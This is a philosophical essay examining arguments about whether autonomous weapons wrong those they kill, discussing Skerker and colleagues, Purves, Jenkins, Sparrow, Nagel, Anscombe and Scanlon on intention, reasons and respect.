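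Could a machine be reluctant in some functional sense? The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after an error so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. This is nearly the opposite of agent-regret, which is a response to harms that remain when there is nothing to correct. Nobody has made an error in the depot case, so it would not trigger machine guilt.

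### A different intention

Two attacks by two attackers are always separate events, so Skerker and colleagues must mean that the strikes are different *kinds* of action. But any two strikes are alike under some descriptions (both burn a depot, both kill four people) and different under others (only one is carried out by a lieutenant). The dispute is about which descriptions matter to the people in the house, and one candidate is the attacker's intention.

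In the standard example, from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves a pump handle up and down, which pumps poisoned water into a house and so poisons the people who live there. On her view he performs one action with several descriptions, and he may do it intentionally under some descriptions and not others. If his energetic pumping frightens a squirrel, he has frightened it, but not intentionally. Donald Davidson agreed. In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, all in a single action. Davidson added that a movement counts as an action only if, under at least one description, it was caused by a desire and a belief that together give the agent reason for it.

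The lieutenant launches the missile and burns the depot intentionally, and she kills the family knowingly but not intentionally. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows about the poison and says he didn't care about that, he was only doing his job of pumping. She holds that this answer would not make the poisoning intentional, though she then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. A lieutenant who talked like that pumper would be a worse person than one who agonised, but both could intend the same thing, to burn the fuel. Reluctance and intention are separate, so a difference in one doesn't guarantee a difference in the other.

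Skerker and colleagues say that acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness, and they doubt that an autonomous weapon could feel anything. If they are right, then on Davidson's view the machine performs no action of its own when it fires. The claim that the two strikes are "not the same action" therefore follows from their premises, and it is plausible for the weapons that exist now.

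Even if the machine's strike is not the same action as the lieutenant's, that doesn't give the family a complaint. A landslide that buried the house wouldn't be the same action either, since it isn't an action, and nobody would say that it wronged them. Intentions can make a difference to victims. If the lieutenant had attacked in order to kill the family and frighten the village, she would have wronged them even if the depot had also burned. But the machine has no such intention, and neither does the officer who sent it to burn fuel. The remaining difference is that the lieutenant has a permissible aim and the machine has no aims. Whether a soldier must also act for the right reasons is a further question.

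All of this is compatible with limits on the harm machines may do. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* argues that there must be some constraint against self-driving cars doing harm, even though philosophers have not settled how to understand the cars' behaviour. Such a constraint would bind the people who design and send machines, and it would protect the caretaker's family no more from the weapon than from the lieutenant.

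The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim a finer way of counting actions, on which actions are the same only if they share all their properties. The man's pumping and his poisoning are then two actions. This view has some support, because if the lieutenant's launching the missile is the same action as her killing the family, then she killed them some seconds before they died. A reluctant strike and an indifferent strike would certainly be different actions on this view, but so would pumping at noon and pumping at noon with a smile. Since such a minor difference is enough to make two actions, counting the strikes as two can't show that anybody has disrespected the caretaker.

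### A permission used and a right violated

"Not the same action" could also mean that the strikes differ in their moral or legal character. In this sense, the accountant and the neighbour who read the same page of a woman's papers did different things. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reproduces a passage about a man sawing an oak plank that belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are one act, but Smith has a complaint only because the plank is his.

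This is probably what Skerker and colleagues mean. The lieutenant uses a permission that the caretaker has given her. He has given the machine no such permission, so when its strike kills him, the officer who sent it violates his right. On this reading, the claim follows from their premises and gives the family a real grievance, which the difference in intention did not.

However, it can't then support those premises. The strikes count as different actions because one of them violates the caretaker's right, so hearing that they are different doesn't help someone decide whether it does violate his right. A critic might think the caretaker has accepted proportionate strikes from the enemy army, whatever equipment it uses. She would then say that both strikes use the same permission and are, in the relevant sense, the same action. To persuade her, Skerker and colleagues would have to return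 to the argument about ceding rights. This isn't exactly a fallacy, because the sentence comes after that argument and may only be meant to restate its conclusion vividly, but the sentence doesn't give readers an extra reason to accept that conclusion.

The reading also relies on the idea that collateral killing is permissible only if the victims have given permission. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, distinguish violating a right from infringing it, which means going against the right with justification. Perhaps the caretaker and his daughter never gave up anything, and the lieutenant infringes their rights because the depot matters enough. This account fits the two-year-old much better, since it doesn't need her permission. It also explains why the survivors might deserve compensation after a justified strike, which would be odd if the victims had accepted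 the risk in advance. But a justified infringement needs a good enough reason rather than permission, and the depot is as good a reason for a machine to burn the fuel as for a missile crew to do it.

The strikes may be morally different actions for a reason that doesn't depend on ceding, but this difference may make the machine's strike easier for its owners to justify. Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do on the spot, partly because a programmer doesn't know who the victims and beneficiaries will be. This ignorance can justify a choice that someone who knew could not justify. In the depot case, an engineer who programs a general method for setting ceilings has no particular family in mind, whereas the lieutenant is looking at a particular house with washing in the yard.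 Opponents of autonomous weapons will reply that they are worried precisely because the engineer doesn't have to look at the house.

### What the strike expresses

A man who ends a marriage by text message does something different from a man who ends it in person, even if the words are the same. Perhaps those who send a machine likewise imply that the people at the depot weren't worth an officer losing sleep over. That is a legitimate sense of "different action", and people can wrong each other by insult as well as by injury.

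It is less clear that Skerker and colleagues are entitled to it. They argue from what the attacker is capable of, but the meaning of an act doesn't follow from that and depends heavily on convention. In *Robots and Respect*, which Jenkins and Purves answered in an article of the same title, Robert Sparrow accepts that the strongest form of his own objection requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only an officer's means of killing, he says, the objection will depend on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional".

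Simpson and Müller take this as a reason to think the insult will fade. They point to a remark by Thomas Nagel, whose work on war inspired Sparrow's objection, that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury "in our culture". They also compare killer robots with self-checkout machines, which shoppers disliked at first but soon got used to. The comparison is a little glib, since shoppers use the checkouts every week and people rarely get used to being bombed. Still, it seems right that the meaning of using a particular weapon can change over time.

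It isn't obvious what a collateral death expresses. The army aims the strike at the fuel and sends no message to the caretaker. Villagers who knew the army had two weapons might well be more insulted by its use of the less accurate one, regardless of who or what controlled it. If the army never reveals which attacker it used at the depot, the survivors can't tell whether they have been insulted.

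A critic of autonomous weapons could deny that the objection is about the message a strike sends. The military analyst Paul Scharre has remarked that no tradition gives soldiers a right to a dignified death at enemy hands. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that the worry is about the respect moral agents owe each other, not how horrible the death is. That may be so, but then the critic can no longer rely on a difference in what the two strikes express, and has to say what the officer owed the people killed. For civilians, that brings back the question of what they could reasonably be taken to accept.

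### Why would civilians refuse a safer machine?

Skerker and colleagues say that civilians accept proportionality because it minimises harms that nobody wants. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, they seem to have the same reason to accept the machine. This objection combines Skerker and colleagues' premise with an argument that Simpson and Müller published five years earlier against a different opponent.

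Simpson and Müller use a principle from the philosopher James Lenman: anyone who puts people at risk must take reasonable precautions for each of them, in a way that could be justified to each. They therefore do not simply add up lives. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will probably die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Probably only 11 people would die, but the million could object that the policy makes them less safe for the sake of everyone else. Under another policy, half the population faces no risk and the other half faces a risk of 1 in a million. About ten people would probably die, all in the second half, but everyone would be safer than before.

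Simpson and Müller argue that robots are like the second policy. The side that sends them keeps its own soldiers out of danger, and the enemy's civilians still face some risk, but less than they would from human troops. That risk should be compared with the risk in a war fought by humans, not with peacetime. Villagers below a new dam face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they have good reason to welcome the dam if it makes them less likely to drown. Simpson and Müller add that the risk to civilians must be as low as the technology allows, so they defend strict regulation and reject a ban.

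In a further example with invented figures, the caretaker's district has 60,000 inhabitants, and human crews would kill 30 of them in the coming campaign. Twelve would die in proportionate strikes like the one on the depot, and 18 through mistakes, such as when a tired gunner hits the wrong house or takes a tripod for a mortar. Autonomous weapons would make the same proportionality judgements and kill the same number in those strikes, but would make none of the mistakes. If the mistakes could have killed any inhabitant, each inhabitant's risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000. Skerker and colleagues can't dismiss this example as unrealistic, because they think machines could make far fewer such mistakes.

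The caretaker would surely choose the machines. His wife would choose them too on behalf of their daughter, and she may have to, because parents who accept a risk for a small child must go by the child's interests, and a two-year-old has no interest in whether the stranger who endangers her is reluctant. If parental acceptance is what makes it permissible to endanger children, as it might have to be on the contract view, it apparently favours the weapon that Skerker and colleagues say civilians cannot accept.

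One reply is that soldiers' reluctance to kill limits the number of attacks. An army that no longer has to ask lieutenants to kill families may attack more often. If human crews would make 15 attacks that kill two civilians each on average, and machines would make 40 that kill 0.8 each, the crews would kill 30 civilians and the machines 32. This worry is serious, possibly more serious than anything else in the debate. But it concerns casualties, and Skerker and colleagues set such worries aside to find an objection of principle. Simpson and Müller would agree that weapons with that record should not be used.

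People may also simply hate the idea of being killed by a machine. Simpson and Müller take this seriously. Some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes a tax, and some people might similarly prefer a higher risk of death from humans to a lower risk from robots. In the caretaker's district, though, acting on that preference would lead to 18 more deaths, and many of those 18 people may not share it. It is hard to see how terms meant to bind everyone could include it.

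The best reply is probably that benefiting from an arrangement is different from being able to enter it. A couple can't appoint a computer program as their daughter's legal guardian, however well it would choose her schools, because a guardian has to be someone who can owe her something. Skerker and colleagues could likewise say that only duty-bearers can enter the contract, and that harm reduction settles its terms only once the parties are in place. On that view, their remark about harms that nobody wants doesn't commit them to accepting the machine. But the caretaker, like the enlisted soldier, could give his permission to the officer who uses the weapon, unless using it means she no longer counts as the attacker.

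Someone might still feel that the family has lost something. If a woman is in hospital and her brother pays an entertaining stranger to visit in his place, she may enjoy the stranger's visits more, and even be glad of the swap, but still have a complaint against her brother. Perhaps the caretaker could likewise prefer the machine and still be entitled to an attacker who minded killing him. That would be a *pro tanto* objection of the sort Skerker and colleagues seek. But it would not show that the caretaker had withheld his permission, since he would have chosen the machine if anyone had asked.

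At the depot, the two attackers are equally dangerous, so the family would give up nothing by insisting on a human. The contract could require a human as a tie-breaker. But then the same machine strike on the same house would wrong the caretaker if machines were only as safe as soldiers across the war, but not if they were safer.

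## The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend a different objection to autonomous weapons, which does not depend on permission. Two of them co-wrote the paper on the martial contract five years later. They argue that anyone who decides whether another person lives or dies must decide for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot. If they are right, an enemy soldier has a complaint about a machine that picks exactly the targets a good soldier would pick, whether or not he ceded anything.

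They rely on two imaginary soldiers. The racist soldier fights for a country that is defending itself in a just war. He fights because he hates the enemy's race, and he kills scores of them, but he shoots only at legitimate targets and keeps to the rules. The sociopathic soldier fights in a similar war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He isn't a sadist and gets no pleasure from hurting people, but the fact that an act would hurt someone never strikes him as a reason not to do it. He too obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality, and his indifference makes him very effective. (Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes him as killing "indiscriminately", which would spoil the example, since everyone already has good reason to object to a man who shoots at random.)

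Purves and colleagues find it objectionable to send either man to war. They infer that the problem lies in the men's reasons, since both men follow the rules. The racist acts for bad reasons, and the sociopath cannot act for moral ones. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine cannot act for any reason, because it lacks both the beliefs and desires that Davidson's theory requires and the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of an act, which other theories require. They conclude that it cannot act for the right reasons, and that sending it to war is objectionable for much the same reason as sending the two men. Madock replies in a note that machines do have reasons, though not humanlike ones. We can suppose for now that they have none.

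The sociopathic soldier gets every decision right, but Purves and colleagues are still uneasy about him. They compare this unease with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to execute twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. On one reading, he objects to utilitarianism because it makes this answer look obvious, when Jim ought to find it terrible. The sociopath would accept the offer and not understand why anyone found it troubling.

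These examples are hard to judge as described. An officer who found out about either man would worry about what he might do to a prisoner when nobody was watching, and readers may keep worrying even after they learn that he will behave perfectly. Suppose the officer somehow knows that the racist will never break a rule, and the only other man available is decent but a poor shot who will probably kill two bystanders. Sending the racist no longer seems wrong, though it still seems a pity. Purves and colleagues could accept this, because they claim only that there is a strong *pro tanto* reason against autonomous weapons, which a much better record could outweigh. Their critics deny that there is any such reason.

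Another possible objection is that a soldier's motives are his own business as long as his country's aims are good. Purves and colleagues reply with a variant in which the state, possibly modelled on the Confederacy, sends racist soldiers as official policy and so endorses their hatred. They draw a parallel with sociopaths, a few of whom get into every army because they are hard to screen out. Tolerating those few is different from deciding to fight wars with large numbers of them, and an army that buys autonomous weapons has likewise made a decision.

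The difference is real, but the racist policy is vile mainly because the state endorses contempt for a group of people. A state that buys machines need not endorse contempt for anyone, and may buy them because they kill fewer bystanders. A closer comparison would be a state that recruited sociopaths because they panic less and so shoot fewer civilians by mistake. Many people would still dislike that policy, but it is much less obvious that the enemy would have grounds to complain about it.

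The principle may also rule out too much. A driverless car that must hit either a cyclist or a pedestrian can't act for the right reasons either. Purves and colleagues reply that such cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely make these decisions, and they are willing to accept that no autonomous system might meet the standard. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that the difference in numbers is slight, because enemy soldiers are legitimate targets and only accidental civilian deaths should count. But this objection misses the point of the racist soldier example, since that soldier kills only legitimate targets.

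In a more extreme case, Madock imagines two countries that settle their disputes by sending machines to fight each other in an empty zone, where nobody gets hurt. He thinks the objection would absurdly forbid this war, the safest imaginable, because the machines still act for no reasons. But the objection need not forbid it, because the principle covers decisions about life and death, and a machine that wrecks another machine makes no such decision.

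### Rules and mistakes

The same 2015 paper also argues that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. It draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that mechanically following any code of conduct, however subtle, will eventually be wrong in some case. For example, an army might program its machine not to fire at anyone who has dropped his rifle. Then a man drops his rifle to pick up a detonator, so the programmers add an exception for people who reach for another weapon. Then a man drops his rifle and reaches for a machine gun because it has fallen on his wounded friend. A sensible soldier would understand what each man was doing without needing a rule for it.

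Purves and colleagues add that even philosophers who favour moral rules, such as Kantians and rule-consequentialists, admit that applying them takes judgement. They conclude that no machine will ever exercise moral judgement, because machines can only follow rules.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) replies that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody would have to write them down. Learning from examples has since become the usual way to build AI. Such a system still follows step-by-step instructions, but these are instructions for calculating and needn't form a moral code that anyone could state. So even if McDowell is right about morality, a machine could still hold its fire when the man reaches for his friend.

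Purves and colleagues also introduced the division of mistakes into empirical, practical and moral ones. On this division, a machine with poor moral judgement might still choose targets better than a person with good judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier of sound judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the soldier's twenty errors could all be empirical or practical, while the machine's five could all be moral. The villagers would then be safer with the machine, even though its moral judgement is worse.

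Purves and colleagues concede that this has some force and fall back on the claim about reasons. They need that claim if the objection is to apply to a machine that does whatever a good soldier would do, because such a machine makes no moral mistakes. The argument about rules could show at most that nobody will ever manage to build one.

### The shopkeeper

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) has the standard example of right conduct for the wrong reason. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him, but he does it because honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth.

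Julia Markovits gave a more precise account in 2010, on which an action has moral worth when the person does it for the very reasons that make it right. Overcharging the child would be wrong because, for example, it would take advantage of her, but the shopkeeper charges her fairly because he is thinking about next month's takings. If the man across the street charges fair prices just because he doesn't want to take advantage of children, his honesty has moral worth, even if he never thinks about duty. Purves and colleagues say that their objection, that machines are incapable of morally worthy actions, fits this account.

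Perhaps the racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier are like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a child the fair price only out of self-interest. But the shopkeeper doesn't wrong the child. She pays the right price, and her mother has no reason to send her to a more expensive shop with a nicer owner. Kant was explaining why the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit. Customers don't feel disrespected when a vending machine gives them the right change, though the machine deserves no moral credit either.

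Purves and colleagues borrow a better example from the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. A man might give Mary flowers to cheer her up or to make her boyfriend jealous. The first act is generous and the second is spiteful, although the flowers are the same, and Mary would surely mind if she found out that he wanted to make her boyfriend jealous. But Mary had no right to any flowers. She would mind because people value a gift partly for the thought behind it, whereas customers mostly just want the correct change. A soldier's claim not to be shot by the enemy after he surrenders looks more like a customer's claim to the correct change than like a hope for flowers.

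### The two bombers

Many philosophers think that motives and intentions affect how we should judge a person but not usually whether the act is permissible. They have mostly debated this using two hypothetical bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills civilians on purpose, to demoralise the enemy. Most people think that only the tactical bomber's raid can be permissible, even if the same number die in both. The traditional doctrine of double effect explains this difference by what each bomber intends.

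Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it was a mistake to judge whether an act is permissible by the agent's intention. She imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. It would be very odd to tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. He wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions.

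T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). On his view, terror bombing is wrong because frightening the enemy's population doesn't justify killing civilians, whatever the pilot intends. Destroying an important factory may justify some deaths, even if the pilot enjoys causing them. His enjoyment shows something awful about his character, and perhaps about how he will act in the future. By the same reasoning, the racist soldier's shots are permissible, even though he is hateful.

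Purves and colleagues can appeal to a long tradition. Augustine and Aquinas cared about the state of a soldier's will when he kills, and writers on the ethics of war have always required a right intention from those who start one. Dombrovszki answers that the requirement applies only to political and military leaders. Soldiers act under orders, so it is enough if their commanders give those orders with the right intention. As history, this overlooks Augustine, but it is a reasonable proposal about what the requirement should be. An autonomous weapon would also meet that requirement, provided that the people who sent it had the right intention.

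A stronger reply is that acting in an official role doesn't make someone's intentions irrelevant. Purves and colleagues mention police officers. Suppose a policeman stops only speeding drivers whose race he dislikes. The drivers he stops have a complaint even though they were speeding. Scanlon himself allowed exceptions of this kind, so perhaps the racist soldier also wrongs the people he shoots, at least if he picks them out by race from several legitimate targets.

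However, a speed camera has no attitude to anybody's race, so a driver it catches has no such complaint. Nor can he object that it didn't have the right reasons for fining him. So the policeman's case supports a duty not to act for certain bad reasons, which a machine without reasons can't breach. Purves and colleagues need a duty to act for good reasons, and examples of that are much harder to find.

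Autonomous weapons also raise a problem for the view that intention determines whether an attack is permissible. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills thirty civilians who live beside it. Its workings may be too opaque for anyone to tell which result it was pursuing and which was a side effect. If permissibility depends on that, nobody can tell whether the raid was permissible. And if the machine has no intentions at all, then the intention to kill civilians, which was supposed to make terror bombing wrong, is absent. An army could then apparently make such a raid permissible by giving it to a machine, which nobody should accept. It would be better to look at the commanders' intentions, or to drop intention and ask what justified the deaths.

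On Scanlon's view, a weapon's opacity would still matter, but only because it makes the weapon's behavior hard to predict. A weapon that targets the factory will stop attacking once the factory is destroyed, while one that targets the civilians may follow them to the next village. A machine that behaves like a good soldier in every situation would stop, so its opacity would not raise even this worry.

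### No bad motives either

Skerker and colleagues admit that the 2015 objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. They also admit that if most soldiers acted from evil motives, anyone who cared about motives would have to welcome the machines.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that it is morally better to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons than real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. On its account, human troops would be preferable on the basis of reasons alone only if they were ideal, and even then the lives that machines might save could count for more.

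Heller (2023) makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he decides to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat. According to Schieman, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book that robots need only obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do, since soldiers often break them.

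These are good reasons not to romanticise soldiers, but showing that soldiers may not kill for the right reasons falls well short of showing that they are worse than machines. Suppose that of a hundred soldiers, seventy kill for the right reasons, twenty out of indifference and ten out of hatred. Using a hundred machines instead would replace the seventy conscientious killers as well as the ten hateful ones. If killing for the right reasons is good and killing from hatred is bad, the machines are better only if each hateful killing is more than seven times as bad as each conscientious one is good. And if soldiers have a duty to act for the right reasons, thirty of the soldiers fall short of it, as do all the machines.

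The calculation looks quite different if soldiers only have a duty not to kill for bad reasons, because then ten soldiers breach it and no machine does. So the argument for preferring machines depends, like the speed camera example, on the claim that having bad reasons is worse than having none. That claim seems right, at least from the point of view of the person being targeted, who might well be sorry to lose the seventy but has more to fear from the ten.

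### The capacity and its exercise

Skerker and colleagues try to avoid this problem by requiring only that a soldier have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it, because that capacity is part of what makes him a duty-bearer. All hundred soldiers in the example could meet this requirement, and none of the machines would. Skerker and colleagues therefore don't have to claim that soldiers must act for the right reasons, or that most of them do.

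Skerker and colleagues present this as vindicating the earlier objection, but it also abandons half of it. The racist soldier can act for moral reasons but doesn't, at least where the enemy is concerned. So if he shoots only the people a decent soldier would shoot, he seems to have the same permission as the decent soldier, and the men he kills have no complaint. Skerker and colleagues do say that killing a soldier wantonly wrongs him, and they could try to count killing from hatred as wanton. But then it would matter whether a soldier uses his capacity to act for moral reasons, not just whether he has it. The 2015 argument began from the conviction that there is something wrong with sending this man. On the 2020 account, we can no longer draw any conclusions about machines from that conviction.

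Their demand for reluctance fits this rule, since it too requires only the capacity. Their exclusion of sociopaths fits less easily. Skerker and colleagues say that the groups they exclude cannot see the enemy as morally valuable, or "engage in no moral deliberation", or "feel no moral tension" about killing. Only the first of these plainly describes an inability. Taken literally, the other two would also exclude a tired gunner who has stopped thinking about killing, whom Skerker and colleagues want to include. So they must mean that a sociopath is *unable* to deliberate morally or feel the tension.

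That is consistent, but it makes the sadism in their example irrelevant. They exclude "sociopathic killers who derive sadistic pleasure from killing", and the pleasure is surely what makes readers recoil. Consider a sadist who isn't a sociopath. He understands that his enemy's life is as precious as his own, which is part of why he enjoys taking it. He fully has the capacity required of a duty-bearer, whereas the sociopath of 2015, who takes no pleasure in anyone's pain, does not. If both follow the rules, then on this account soldiers can cede their rights to the sadist but not to the sociopath, although few soldiers would rather face the sadist.

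A capacity the killer never used might still matter to his victim, because it makes the killer someone the victim's family can blame, argue with and ask for an apology. Being able to do this is valuable when the killer has done something wrong. But on this account the racist's shots were permissible, so it isn't clear what the family would be blaming him for, apart from being a racist.

It is also less clear than the argument requires who has the capacity and who lacks it. Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, and they cite findings that support this. But they acknowledge that the findings also fit the view that psychopaths can recognise that an act is wrong and aren't moved by it. If that view is correct, the sociopathic soldier may be able to understand his duties as well as anyone, and Skerker and colleagues would have to decide whether understanding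 without feeling is enough for the capacity. Whether he wrongs the men he kills could then depend on how psychologists settle the dispute, even though the men would die in the same way and for the same military purpose on either view.

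## The cruise missile and the landmine: whether older weapons show more respect

Suppose an enemy sentry is standing on a bridge. A sniper who has been watching him might shoot him, or an officer on a submarine 1,000 kilometres away might fire a cruise missile at the bridge. He might step on a mine buried months earlier, or an autonomous weapon might find him and open fire. If killing him with the autonomous weapon is disrespectful because nobody ever thought about him, killing him with the mine seems just as bad, and the missile may not be much better. Yet few people think that killing soldiers with a cruise missile disrespects them. Anyone who objects to the autonomous weapon on this ground must either object to many ordinary weapons too, or identify something that the submarine officer gives the sentry and the autonomous weapon's commander doesn't.

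### Hostility as a relation between people

Philosophers usually approach this problem through Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay written during the Vietnam War, in which he tries to explain why some acts of war are wrong however much good they would do. He thinks hostility is a relation between people and must be directed at whatever makes the other person an opponent. A passenger overcharged by a taxi driver may argue about the fare, but mocking the driver's accent or flattening one of his tyres would be out of place. Similarly, a soldier may machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at him, but may not shoot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him, even if that would let the soldier take the man alive.

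Nagel finds the underlying idea hard to state, but it is roughly that whatever one person does to another on purpose must be "aimed at him as a subject" and should express an attitude that he could recognise as directed at him. An attacker who merely takes the easiest path to some goal isn't dealing with his victim as a person, and his attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". It helps to ask what the attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can tell his enemy that one of them has to die. Nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to be killed to give their government an incentive to surrender, because that explanation is addressed to the world at large.

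The same idea restricts what soldiers may do to each other. Nagel argues that dum-dum bullets, flamethrowers and napalm attack the man and not just the soldier, since they injure him far more than is necessary to stop him. But in one note he admits that he doesn't know why soldiers may try to kill their attackers instead of just trying to stop them. In another he wonders whether modern war has become too large and impersonal to be an acceptable form of hostility, in which case his principle would in practice forbid war.

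### Sparrow's objection

Robert Sparrow based an objection to autonomous weapons on this essay in 2016. He argues that an attacker who checks whether a man is a civilian acknowledges that the man might have a claim not to be attacked, and that soldiers can in this way relate to their enemies as people even while trying to kill them. When a machine does the checking, that relationship is missing. In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves quote his complaint that "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies. The complaint applies even if the machine checks perfectly.

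Skerker and colleagues suggest in a note that Sparrow has misread Nagel. They think Nagel cared about how an attack treats its target, and that it treats him with respect if it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, rather than for his ethnicity or location. A weapon that attacked only armed soldiers could meet that condition.

This is right about most of the examples. Shooting the grenade-thrower's family would be just as wrong if a machine did it. (Choice may not be the right test, though. Nagel allows soldiers to attack a conscript who is driving a tank towards them, even if he has only love in his heart, because he is dangerous.) But Nagel also says that an attack should express an attitude to its victim, and a machine has no attitude to express. When he wrote, he could assume that a person was carrying out any attack aimed at the right target, so he had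 no reason to ask whether the target or the person's involvement mattered.

Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the objection requires the robot itself to do the killing, which makes the objection harder to defend. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and she can have the same relationship with the enemy as an officer who launches a missile. If the robot is a full moral agent, it can have that relationship itself. So the objection needs a machine with enough agency to interrupt the officer's relationship with the enemy but not enough to respect him. Sparrow is tempted to think that a complex machine might be like this, but he accepts that some weapons under development probably have no agency at all.

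### Shells, missiles and mines

In their reply, also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves say that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". Critics have complained that when an officer launches an autonomous weapon, she doesn't know who will die, it isn't yet settled who will die, and she has no personal relationship with those who do. But a gun crew that shells a map reference doesn't know who is there either. The submarine officer may know that a company is asleep in a barracks without knowing any of the soldiers' names. When someone lays a mine, its eventual victim may not even have enlisted yet.

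Sparrow had already considered this comparison, and said it might make people more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots. Many people do find mines sinister, but that may be partly because mines also kill civilians, even after the war has ended. If a mine could explode only under a soldier whom it was permissible to shoot, and never under one walking over to surrender, much of the horror would seem to go, even though the mine would still not be aimed at anyone in particular. So unease about real mines is a poor guide to how we should judge a machine that makes no mistakes.

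The cruise missile is the harder case for Sparrow. If the submarine officer has a relationship of respect with the men in the barracks, it can't consist of much more than the decision that soldiers in that building may be killed. The commander of an autonomous weapon has decided that soldiers of a certain description, in a certain area, may be killed. By Nagel's standard, her decision might even be more respectful, because it picks people out by what they are doing, whereas the missile will kill whoever is at the target coordinates when it arrives, including a cook's visiting brother.

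Jenkins and Purves go further in *Robots and Respect*. They argue that if an army may send soldiers to do a job, and machines would do it with fewer civilian casualties, then sending the machines is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. Nagel objected that bombing cities attacks an army through the everyday lives of its countrymen, which a weapon that never hits civilians cannot do. Enemy soldiers would also benefit, because they would know that the machine would not attack them if they surrendered or lay wounded. Jenkins and Purves add in a note that armies may be exploiting their own soldiers by making them bear the moral responsibility for killing, and that machines could relieve them of it.

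Sparrow thinks it is not enough for a machine to do better than soldiers usually do. A platoon that carelessly killed two civilians for every ten fighters could not excuse itself by pointing out that other platoons kill three, because people can demand that soldiers never kill civilians carelessly. This argument seems correct about carelessness, but it applies less clearly to honest mistakes, and it doesn't apply to a machine that makes no mistakes.

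Still, sparing villagers mainly shows respect for the villagers. A surgeon who operates on one patient without permission doesn't show him more respect by taking excellent care of everyone else on the ward. The sentry could be glad that the machine spares civilians and would have spared him if he had put his hands up, and still ask whether being killed by it wronged him.

### The officer in the submarine

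In 2016, Jenkins and Purves wrote that there was no difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. Four years later, writing with Skerker, they argued that there was one. They concede that distance makes it easier for a missile officer to avoid thinking about the people he kills. But he makes the targeting decision himself, they say, and because he is a duty-bearer he can "intellectually grapple with the weight of his actions". He knows that an enemy missile could kill him and his fellow citizens too, and that the people he targets value their lives as much as he values his. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets without any of this understanding.

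On this account the officer needn't see his victims or know anything about them, provided he could take their deaths seriously, so the account permits the cruise missile. But it seems to permit the autonomous weapon as well, since its commander is just as mortal as the officer and just as able to grapple with the weight of her actions. Whether it does depends on whether she still counts as targeting the sentry when the machine selects him.

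The landmine shows that the answer may be odd. The soldier who lays a mine on a path doesn't choose which sentry will step on it. Skerker and colleagues grant that an unsophisticated machine is only a means by which a human kills, so the mine presumably doesn't violate the martial contract. Now suppose that engineers give it a camera, then teach it to recognise uniforms, then to recognise surrender, and finally put it on wheels. At some point, a weapon that soldiers may use against each other becomes one that violates the rights of everyone it attacks, even though most of the changes made it less likely to kill anyone it shouldn't. Skerker and colleagues could reply that the crude mine is objectionable in many other ways, but most of those objections concern harm to civilians such as shepherds. The sentry is a legitimate target, and it is hard to see why he should prefer the crude mine.

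### Evil weapons and conventional respect

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He allows that only a very strict moralist would refuse to use such a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake, but he says its use would be "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".

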